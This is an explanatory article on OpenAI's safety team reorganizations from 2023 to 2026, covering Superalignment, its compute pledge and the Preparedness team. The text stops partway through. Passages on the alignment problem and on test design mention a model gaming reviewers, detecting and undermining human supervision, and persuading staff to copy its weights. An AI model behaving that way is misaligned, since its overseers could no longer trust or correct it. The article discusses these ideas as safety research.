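# OpenAI's safety team reorganizations, 2023 to 2026

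## OpenAI's safety teams and what a reorganization can change

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The company has several teams that work to make its models safe, and it has reorganized them often since 2023. It has founded teams, split up their work, merged them into others and closed them, and most of the people who led them have left the company or moved to other jobs. Because the teams did different kinds of work and the changes also varied, news that OpenAI has closed a safety team is less informative without details of what the team did and what happened to its work.

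### The company and its board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, under the nonprofit's control, to pay for research on a larger scale. On October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a company that must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of others besides its shareholders). The Foundation holds a 26% stake in the Group, which the board's chair, Bret Taylor, valued at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, and a Foundation committee, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees the company's safety decisions.

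The nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. In an announcement that day, the board said it did so because Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors (OpenAI, 2023). Besides Altman and the outgoing chairman, Greg Brockman, the board had four members: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a research center at Georgetown University. Four days later, OpenAI decided to rehire Altman. Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on a new board, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left.

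Altman's dismissal is often described as a fight between caution and speed, but WilmerHale, the law firm that the new board hired to investigate, attributed it to a loss of trust between him and the directors. According to the summary that OpenAI released, the firm found that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances were not the cause. It also found that the old board's public statement had described its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. However, Taylor and Summers, who got their board seats through the settlement, oversaw the inquiry, and the public has only the summary. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner and McCauley have since testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit model.

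The crisis mattered for the safety teams because Sutskever was also one of the two leaders of Superalignment, the team working on how to align AI much more capable than people. The team kept its name and task after November, but neither of its leaders now sat on the board, which could dismiss the chief executive. In a message that he and Taylor sent to staff on his return, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee. He thanked many colleagues by first name, including Lilian Weng, Miles Brundage, Jan Leike and Aleksander Madry, who together led much of the company's work on safety and policy. By the end of 2024 all four had resigned or moved to other work.

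### Four kinds of safety work

"Safety" at an AI company covers jobs with little in common day to day. Long-term alignment research concerns how to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model is trained toward the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In an October paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) conceded that these techniques "will not work for superintelligence," because people could not reliably supervise a system much smarter than they are. Long-term alignment research may not affect a product for years.

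Assessing dangerous capabilities means measuring what harm a model could do if people misused it or if it acted on its own. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI hired cybersecurity experts to test it. They found that the model could explain some software weaknesses if the source code was short enough, but was poor at building attacks to exploit them. Other testers asked both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and in some cases GPT-4 saved them several hours. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, found in preliminary experiments that early versions could not copy themselves and gather resources without help.

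Keeping deployed products safe is more like maintenance. Staff build filters, watch for misuse after launch and fix problems that testing missed. After the cybersecurity tests, for example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious requests and expanded its monitoring for abuse.

Policy advisers tell executives, and sometimes governments, what more capable AI would require of them. They don't produce models or filters, and their advice is useful only if someone acts on it. Alignment research and policy advice are easier to postpone than capability tests and product safeguards because they seldom have a launch date to work toward.

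### The division of 2023

Until the summer of 2023, OpenAI had a single head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, who had led similar teams at Facebook and Airbnb. In the internet industry, where the term comes from, "trust and safety" mostly means dealing with user behavior such as fraud, harassment and forbidden content. Willner left the role in July after a year and a half and became an adviser. He wrote in a post, quoted by the news site The Decoder, that he had young children and an intense job and had to put one of them first.

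OpenAI looked for a successor, then ended the search. By December, three teams were replacing the division, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team*, which relayed a report in The Information. Safety Systems would handle the safe deployment of advanced models, Preparedness would assess the risks of new models, and Superalignment would work on AI that surpasses humans.

However, OpenAI had been building the three teams for separate reasons, rather than splitting one division into three. Its October paper had described Safety Systems as an existing effort and the other two as new. When no one succeeded Willner, these were the teams the company already had in place. The basis for dividing the work also changed. Trust and safety had been organized around users' behavior, whereas the three teams divided the work by how capable the model was, from products already on sale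 to systems that did not yet exist.

In practice, the teams relied on one another's work. On December 18, 2023, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which set rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and for the safeguards they require. Under these rules, the Preparedness team ran tests and forecasts, collected proposals for safeguards from Safety Systems, Superalignment and the security and policy research teams, and compiled the results in regular reports. These went to a new Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, which advised the leadership and the board.

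### Five things that can change

Outsiders usually learn of a reorganization when a team's name disappears or its leader gets a new title. The name matters less than the other changes, which can happen even if the name stays the same.

A team's *mandate* is the task it exists to do. Superalignment's mandate was unusually definite. It was to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence within four years. A mandate can narrow even when the person in charge stays. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic, a rival company, in February 2026 to run Preparedness. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that by August Scandinaro was working on the implications of AI that improves itself, which is only part of the old job.

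A reorganization can change a team's *reporting line*, the chain of managers to whom it answers. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, an executive responsible for both research and safety. A manager decides what the team does first and whether its objections reach more senior managers, so a new manager can change the team's work even if its mandate stays the same.

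A *decision right* is the recognized power to approve, delay or stop something, rather than just advise on it. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft shared a Deployment Safety Board that held one. The board had to approve either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain capability level, but it had no say in whether to train the model. The Safety and Security Committee has the authority to halt a release, according to Fortune (2025). By contrast, the Preparedness team had a duty to test and recommend under the December 2023 rules.

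*Resources* are people and computing power. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. A head count can mislead for research, because people who study how large models behave need computers to train and run them. That is why OpenAI's promise to give Superalignment 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 drew so much attention.

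Finally, a reorganization can change a team's *freedom to publish*. In October 2023, OpenAI committed to sharing Superalignment's results broadly so that other developers could use them. If a team has to clear every paper with a department concerned about the product's reputation, it may do the same research as before, but outsiders will see less of it, and they will probably see the least of the unflattering results.

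A safety team's size and its authority can change separately, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company has twelve people who test each new model for help with making biological weapons, and no model goes on sale without their leader's signature. The company then moves them into its research division. All twelve stay, with the same budget and tests, but they now report their findings to the research director, who decides alone. A staff count would show no change, but the team could no longer block a release. Now suppose the company instead cuts the team to four but still requires the leader's signature. The press would accurately report that safety had lost two-thirds of its people. The remaining four could still stop a launch, though they might not have time to find out whether they should.

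### Disbanded, absorbed, reassigned, resigned

*Disbanding* a team ends it as a unit with its own leader and mandate, whether or not its staff and tasks continue elsewhere. In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a team that promoted the company's stated mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that all seven of the team's employees moved to other teams.

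*Absorption* moves a team into a larger one, keeping its members and tasks together under the larger team's priorities. In 2025, Model Behavior, the team that shaped how ChatGPT responds, joined the group responsible for post-training (the stage at which developers teach a model how to respond, follow instructions and refuse). Superalignment fits this definition less well. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and moved its remaining members into broader research efforts.

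When a company *reassigns a leader*, the team continues under someone else. This happened twice at Preparedness, with Madry in July 2024 and then with Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who left management in 2025 for hands-on work on healthcare. A *resignation* is the easiest of these events to see from outside, but outsiders learn the least from it alone because people leave for private reasons, as Willner did. They learn more from what the company does with the empty post. TNW reported that Johannes Heidecke took over Safety Systems when Weng gave it up in 2024. Willner's post, however, ended when he left.

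Press accounts often conflate these events. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) grouped the exits of head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, chief futurist Joshua Achiam, and Heidecke as a "spate of departures" from the safety and alignment teams. Heidecke's exit coincided with a new reporting line for the safety teams. Achiam was no longer on such a team when he resigned in July, because OpenAI had already disbanded Mission Alignment, which he led. Gizmodo described Mission Alignment as the apparent successor to Superalignment, although Superalignment did technical research and Mission Alignment had a different task. The count of dismantled teams also varies. TNW called Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI had dismantled, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, a team that advised on preparing for AGI. Including Mission Alignment would bring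 the total to four, or three if OpenAI is right that it never disbanded Preparedness.

### The units, 2023 to 2026

| Unit | Created | Leader | Ended or changed | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | By early 2022 | Dave Willner | Willner left in July 2023; OpenAI had dropped the search for a successor by December | Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness |
| Superalignment | July 2023 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 | Other research teams |
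| Safety Systems | By October 2023 | Lilian Weng; Johannes Heidecke from 2024; Saachi Jain from July 2026, at first as interim head | Continues; came under joint research and safety leadership in July 2026 | Stayed with the team |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | Aleksander Madry; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela; Dylan Scandinaro from February 2026 | **Disputed.** The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in late July 2026; OpenAI told TNW that it had not | Separate leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all under Jain (not disputed) |
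| AGI Readiness | By 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI dissolved it in October 2024 | Other teams, which according to Kolter do some of its research |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 | Seven employees moved to other teams; Achiam became chief futurist |
| Model Behavior | About 2023 | Joanne Jang | Joined a larger team in September 2025 | Post-training |

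## Superalignment, the team for controlling future superhuman AI

OpenAI announced Superalignment on July 5, 2023, with two leaders, a four-year deadline and a promise of computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Because the deadline and the promise were public, outsiders can check more about Superalignment than about OpenAI's other safety teams. The promise is still hard to check because its wording allowed several very different amounts of computing power.

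### The problem of checking a more capable system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback breaks down when reviewers can't tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a model writes two versions of a program to run a power grid, each a million lines long, using methods no engineer has seen. The reviewers will pick the version that looks right to them. If it has a flaw they can't see, training rewards the flaw along with everything else. After enough of this training, the model may learn to satisfy reviewers rather than to do sound work.

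Better reviewers only postpone the problem, since a sufficiently capable model would outclass even the best of them. A footnote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) adds two concerns. A model that behaves well in training might behave differently when people use it for other things. It might also detect and undermine human supervision, in which case people could learn very little from its good behavior during training.

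OpenAI did not know how fast AI would develop over the next few years, so it chose the harder target, superintelligence rather than AGI. It also thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction." Methods designed only for AGI might have been out of date soon after the team finished them.

### The plan of July 2023

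OpenAI planned for its staff to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher," an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a person, rather than work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves. The company would then run this system on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align more capable systems, one after another. The human level is important because people can still check the work of a system about as capable as they are, even if it takes effort, but could not do so if the first automated researcher were already far ahead of them.

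Getting to that first system would take three steps. The team would begin by developing a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge. One approach, *scalable oversight*, uses AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. In the power grid example, a second model could read the million lines and point to one it considers faulty. The reviewer would then judge only that line, which is much easier than finding it. Where even this help fails, the team would depend on *generalization*. It would train a model on tasks that people can check and study whether the intended behavior carries over to tasks they can't.

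The next step was to validate the trained model with two automated searches, one for situations in which it behaves badly and the other, called automated interpretability, for problems in its internal workings that had not yet shown up in its behavior.

Finally, the team would test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that its techniques caught the worst kinds of misalignment. The test's usefulness depends on how closely those models resemble ones that become misaligned by accident. A model trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that has learned to hide its aims without anyone intending it.

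Much of this continued earlier work. Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever, had been OpenAI's head of alignment. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike's alignment team had worked on training models with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research. Most of its members joined Superalignment, which therefore held most of OpenAI's long-term alignment research.

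An obvious objection to the plan is that it is circular, because researchers would need a trustworthy AI system to learn how to make AI systems trustworthy. If the automated researcher were subtly misaligned, its research might be flawed in ways that helped make the next system misaligned too. The plan reduces this problem because people would have to establish trust only once, in a system near their own level that they had tested before relying on it. The problem remains, however, because a chain of such systems might not stay trustworthy all the way to superintelligence.

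OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and acknowledged that the team might fail. It defined success as producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. If the team could not reach a very high level of confidence by July 2027, OpenAI hoped its findings would at least let others plan for that.

### What 20% could mean

OpenAI began its announcement by saying it was starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Later in the announcement, it added a time frame, saying it would dedicate that compute "over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

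Taken literally, this was a fifth of what the company had already secured, so it would not grow as OpenAI acquired more chips. But the wording did not specify how the company would spread that amount over the four years, or how much of it would go to Superalignment itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has secured 1,000 units of compute when it pledges a fifth of it, or 200 units. It uses 1,000 units in the first year after the pledge, and its use doubles every year.

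| Year (invented numbers) | Whole company | 200 units spread over four years | 200 units every year | 20% of each year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| 2 | 2,000 | 50 (2.5%) | 200 (10%) | 400 (20%) |
| 3 | 4,000 | 50 (1.3%) | 200 (5%) | 800 (20%) |
| 4 | 8,000 | 50 (0.6%) | 200 (2.5%) | 1,600 (20%) |
| Total | 15,000 | 200 (1.3%) | 800 (5.3%) | 3,000 (20%) |

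If the company spreads the 200 units evenly, alignment research gets 5% of the company's compute in the first year and less than 1% in the fourth. If it sets aside 20% of each year's compute, the research gets fifteen times as much in total. OpenAI's wording best fits the even spread, but people often repeated the pledge as if it meant 20% of all the company's compute. Fortune's headline for its investigation into the pledge used the phrase "20% of its computing power." In a later letter, a group of senators asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's "computing resources" (U.S. Senate, 2024).

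At the time of the announcement, Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount," in a post that AIwire quoted.

### What the team received

The main evidence on whether OpenAI kept the promise is Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation that Fortune published on May 21, days after the team disbanded. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. They did not give an exact share.

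According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI divided its compute among teams in a budget that it reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects. Superalignment's regular budget was far below the promised level, and the company's leaders routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

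The low total does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The team existed for a little over ten months of a four-year period. On an even schedule, it would have received just over 4% of the secured compute by then, also far below 20%. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned which schedule applied. It could have been 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. On that last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 without falling behind.

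The refused requests are stronger evidence against the company. The team was asking for more chips when it had far fewer than OpenAI had promised on any ordinary reading. Reserving a share is meant to protect it from competition with other teams, including those that ran and improved ChatGPT, which presumably wanted the same chips. The lack of an agreed way to calculate the 20% also seems telling, because without one the team could not show its managers the size of the shortfall.

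Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's complaint about compute and said access got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, though one said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true, but if the shortage predated the crisis, the crisis cannot fully explain it.

The crisis cost the team one of its leaders. According to some press reports, Sutskever still led the team remotely after November, but Kahn's sources said he never returned to work, had no access to the team's research and no longer directed it. He had been the team's only member with enough influence in the company to win arguments about compute.

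All six sources were anonymous, and they may have sympathized with the team. They feared losing their jobs, their vested shares in OpenAI or both. The fear about shares had a basis, because OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back vested shares from former employees who criticized it. After the news site Vox reported this, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed," and that the company had never used it. Such agreements make it more likely that former staff criticized OpenAI too little in public than too much. Leike also complained publicly about compute, which supports the most important part of the sources' account.

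Despite the shortage, the team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute.

### The resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, 2024. In a farewell post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, he called the company's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati.

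Leike left at almost the same time. Kahn dated the resignation to Friday, May 17, but an article in Fortune (2024) had quoted colleagues' farewells two days earlier. One of them, the researcher Carroll Wainwright, wrote that no one had "pushed harder" than Leike to make AGI safe and beneficial. Leike explained his decision on Friday. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024) in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI told the about 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

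Leike gave several reasons in a series of posts. The most general was a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over "the company's core priorities," which had reached a breaking point. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." The timeline *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* reproduces a post in which Leike listed what deserved much more of the company's attention, including security, monitoring, preparedness, robustness against attacks, alignment and effects on society. Most of these were other teams' jobs, so the disagreement extended beyond the resources of Leike's own team. Leike did raise those too, writing that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute."

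Sutskever did not publicly connect his departure to safety. His farewell post is weak evidence that he was content, because he had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying," according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). That testimony concerned Altman's honesty, so it doesn't establish that Sutskever left over safety. He seems to have still cared about Superalignment's problem, since he started a company called Safe Superintelligence a month after leaving OpenAI.

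Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate, told Bloomberg more bluntly that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, had wanted significant resources for it, and that people interested in profits, like Altman, had not. Hinton did not work at OpenAI, but his judgment fits what Kahn's sources described.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI said it made the change to integrate Superalignment's work more deeply with its research teams. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said this had begun "weeks ago."

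If the integration began weeks before the two leaders resigned, as OpenAI said, their resignations did not cause the reorganization, and the reorganization may even have contributed to Leike's decision to leave. However, OpenAI had a reason to present the change as planned, and Kahn reported that the remaining staff learned of the disbanding only after Leike resigned. Some projects may have already moved, and the resignations may have settled what would happen to the rest.

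Altman first replied that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do" and that the company was committed to doing it. On Saturday, Brockman posted a longer response signed by both men. They thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They also called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step," strong security, and "harmony of safety and capabilities."

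Kahn read the post as describing a different approach to safety, with more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical ways to make later, more powerful models safe. There is a reasonable case for this approach, since researchers can learn a lot from real models and Superalignment had itself planned to use existing models for its experiments. But testing current models does not show what to do once people can no longer judge the results, which was the problem the team was founded to address. Altman and Brockman also did not respond to the complaint about compute.

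Outside opinion on the new structure was divided. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, published in The Information, Holmes saw some merit in bringing the researchers into the main research organization, but thought critics had good reason to doubt that it would give safety enough priority.

### The pledge after the team

OpenAI maintained the pledge, at least in name, after the team ended. In the summer of 2024, the senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honor the commitment. OpenAI replied that it would continue to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. The company added in its letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across OpenAI, not just one team. On August 1, Altman likewise described the pledge as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire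 company."

OpenAI's original announcement partly supports this. The company expected many teams to contribute, so it did not promise all the compute to the Superalignment team. But the compute was specifically for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI had also written that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. If the 20% covers all safety efforts, it can include this existing work, and the company could meet the target without devoting more compute to superintelligence. Altman's wording also left out "secured to date," which made the promise sound larger.

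The reported testimony from the 2026 trial contains no figure for Superalignment's compute. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, came closest to the subject. Under cross-examination about the enormous amounts of compute that AI development requires, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission," as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Her answer concerned OpenAI's need for computing power from partners such as Microsoft and did not directly address the 20% pledge. It is also in some tension with Superalignment's plan, which called for vast amounts of compute for alignment itself.

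In testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice, Campbell recalled learning at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve AGI Readiness and disband Superalignment. But several news organizations had reported Superalignment's end as it happened in May 2024, and their date is more reliable than a recollection two years later. The jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

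### What the dissolution changed

The largest change was that after May 2024, no team had Superalignment's job of solving a specific problem by July 2027 and persuading outside experts that it had succeeded. Alignment research continued under John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders. But researchers on other teams could do useful work on parts of the problem without anyone being responsible for meeting the deadline or for reporting that the company was going to miss it.

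The team's reporting line had weakened before it closed, because Sutskever had lost his board seat and stopped coming to work, leaving Leike to argue for the team without him. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its staff into the research teams. McGrew, the head of research, had relayed the refusals of the team's requests for compute, so the move probably gave the staff less independence from the people who had turned them down.

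OpenAI never gave Superalignment the power to block a release or stop a training run. Under the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, the team could only propose safeguards. Its influence came from Sutskever's position, and it had lost most of that influence six months before it closed.

The dissolution's effect on resources is harder to judge. OpenAI offered the remaining staff other jobs in the company, so the number of researchers did not immediately fall, although at least six other safety researchers from various teams had left in the preceding months. The team had been getting much less compute than it expected, and some former members may have had better access to chips once they joined larger projects. Accountability clearly got worse. While Superalignment existed, its members knew roughly how much compute they received and could compare it with what OpenAI had promised. Once OpenAI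 counted safety work across the whole company, only someone with access to all of its budgets could check the total, which would depend on what the company chose to call safety.

OpenAI had committed to sharing the team's results, and the team was the obvious group to keep that commitment. After the dissolution, its former members worked under managers with other goals. The dissolution itself did not formally cancel the commitment, and there is no sign that it restricted the researchers' freedom to publish.

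## Preparedness, the team for assessing catastrophic risk

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess what AI models are able to do, especially whether they could help someone cause a catastrophe, while Superalignment dealt with what a very capable model might try to do. Preparedness had three heads in under three years and spent more than ten months of that time without a permanent one. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, but OpenAI says it did not.

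### Abilities rather than intentions

A well-aligned model can still be dangerous. For example, someone might ask a model how to make a virus spread more easily and falsely claim that the work is for a vaccine. If the request looks genuine and the model knows enough virology, it may give useful help. Whatever its aims, a model could not give this help without that knowledge. Training a model to pursue good aims does not remove its knowledge, so someone has to measure separately what a malicious user could do with the model.

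The risk of theft makes this measurement more important. OpenAI asked the new team, among other questions, what criminals or hostile states could do with the stolen weights of a frontier model. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor on leave, set up the team. In a December 2023 talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, he placed the company's safety work on a spectrum, with Safety Systems at one end, trying to stop bad people from exploiting OpenAI's products, and Superalignment at the other, worrying about bad AIs harming people. Preparedness covered the rest, which Madry described as "bad people doing bad things with AI."

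That sounds much like the job of Safety Systems, though the two teams differed mostly in time frame. Preparedness was to track how the abilities of such people change as models improve, and to forecast where they were heading. The work did not divide this neatly, because from the beginning Preparedness also studied the possibility of a model that acts and copies itself without human direction, which is closer to Superalignment's subject.

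OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or could kill or severely harm many people. This includes human extinction, but also a very bad cyberattack on a country's banks. The team therefore had to consider much more ordinary events than the takeover by superintelligent AI that Superalignment hoped to prevent.

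### The mandate and how it narrowed

The October announcement gave the team the job of tracking, evaluating, forecasting and protecting against four kinds of catastrophic risk: individualized persuasion (content tailored to change what a particular person believes or does); cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and autonomous replication and adaptation (a model copying itself to other computers and adjusting to keep running there). The mandate covered models from those OpenAI would build in the near future to AGI.

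The team also had to write the company's policy on these risks. OpenAI called this document a Risk-Informed Development Policy in October and published the first version two months later as the Preparedness Framework.

In a written *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) for a Senate forum on AI, Mądry said that part of the team would look for "unknown unknowns," meaning risks that the company did not yet realize it should track. The team started with a public contest for descriptions of plausible but overlooked dangers. OpenAI offered the ten best entries $25,000 each in credits for using its models, and it received hundreds of entries. The winning ideas included crashing planes by interfering with radio frequencies, tampering with a patient's medicine doses and setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country. OpenAI also used the contest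 to find recruits for the team.

About 70% of the entrants stressed that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, dropped persuasion and reduced the tracked categories to three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. This narrowed the team's mandate more than a year before anyone reported that the team had ended.

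### How the team was to measure danger

The first framework assigned the team most of the technical work. To find the most harm a model could do, staff would begin by testing versions without safeguards, using the most effective prompts they could devise, and versions given extra training for a particular kind of misuse. They would then run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. If the model could help build a weapon only without its safeguards, staff would know how much depended on them.

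A model's success on a test proves that it has an ability, but its failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. Madry told his audience that anyone who says a risk is not yet real had "better be very confident" of having a good basis for it. Testing a specially trained version of a model gives more confidence than testing the ordinary product. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that when the company revised the framework in 2025, it dropped an earlier promise to test models trained to perform better in certain risky fields. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Adler was otherwise glad to see the update.

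In one of the tests OpenAI proposed, people would write instructions for developing a dangerous biological agent, some with only a search engine and others with a search engine and a GPT model. If the second group did no better, the model would add little to what anyone could already find. OpenAI suggested testing both biologists with doctorates and undergraduates who had taken some biology. The undergraduates' results would show whether the model could enable more people to cause harm, rather than just save time for the few who already could.

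In the autonomy tests, a model would try to find and complete paid jobs on the freelance site Fiverr, or to buy server space. In the persuasion test, it would try to convince OpenAI employees to copy its weights to a new location. These examples indicate what the team intended to measure, but they contain no real results. OpenAI labeled them all as illustrative and wrote an X in place of many of the percentages.

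The team would then grade each model on each risk, from low to critical, and the company's rules tied the model's release and further development to those grades. OpenAI called the thresholds between grades speculative and expected to revise them as the research improved.

Testing was to continue before, during and after training, with a new round whenever effective compute, a measure that accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips, had more than doubled. The team also had to forecast dangers, because some safeguards, especially protection against theft, take months to build, and a company that first learns of a danger from a finished model may be too late. In one of OpenAI's hypothetical cases, the team discovers a much better way to prompt a model and recalculates its estimates. It now expects a model still in training to reach the critical grade for cybersecurity within six months,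 so it asks for an urgent review.

The team was to send monthly reports, including any evidence of real misuse, to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board. It also had to manage safety drills, in which staff would rehearse their response to a fast-moving emergency. OpenAI recommended a drill at least once a year, partly to see how the response would stand up to commercial pressure.

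These tasks gave the team no power to block anything, but they gave it a place in the product schedule, which Superalignment had lacked. At a July 2025 company event recorded in OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), the host, Natalie Cone, said the Preparedness team was always swamped because its work was "on the critical path to releasing our products." Cone ran a network of outside specialists who helped the team write test questions in their fields. Being on that path makes a team hard to ignore, but it also creates pressure to finish quickly. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions were not "very fair" and that the company's practices remained rigorous.

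### From Madry to Candela, July 2024

Madry led Preparedness for about nine months. In mid-July 2024, OpenAI told staff he would move to a "bigger role within the research organization," working on reasoning, according to The Information, which broke the story on July 23. A person who had seen the announcement told the publication that the new job appeared much less prominent than the old one.

Altman confirmed the change the same day. He wrote that Madry was working on a "very important research project" and that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng were taking over the team "as part of unifying our safety work" (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI safety leader switches duties to work on "very important research project"*). The company also said Madry would continue doing core safety work, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

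Both descriptions of Madry's new job could be accurate, since a project can matter a lot to a company without giving its leader much say over safety. Nine months after the move, Obsolete quoted an anonymous former senior employee who found it alarming because Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all." That is one person's opinion, but it concerns influence within the company, which OpenAI's statements did not address.

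OpenAI made the reassignment the week before Democratic senators sent Altman a letter about safety on July 22. Several news reports connected the two, but the letter cannot have caused the reassignment unless OpenAI knew it was coming.

Reuters (2024) reported that Candela and Weng would run the team in the meantime, which left open the possibility that Madry would come back, but he did not return to the post. Tejal Patwardhan, an OpenAI researcher who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, managed the team day to day. The team therefore had no gap in leadership in 2024, but two executives and a manager had replaced its single head.

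The reporting line may also have changed. Weng already ran Safety Systems, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI had placed the head of Preparedness within that organization. Altman's phrase about unifying safety work suggests the move began with Madry's departure, but OpenAI did not publish a date.

### The head who became an intern

Candela had spent ten years at Facebook, where he led technical work on responsible AI, and two at LinkedIn. He joined OpenAI's Safety Systems to lead a very small project on how people interact with AI, and then the company asked him to help with Preparedness. After Weng left OpenAI in November 2024, Candela was the only one of the two successors still in place.

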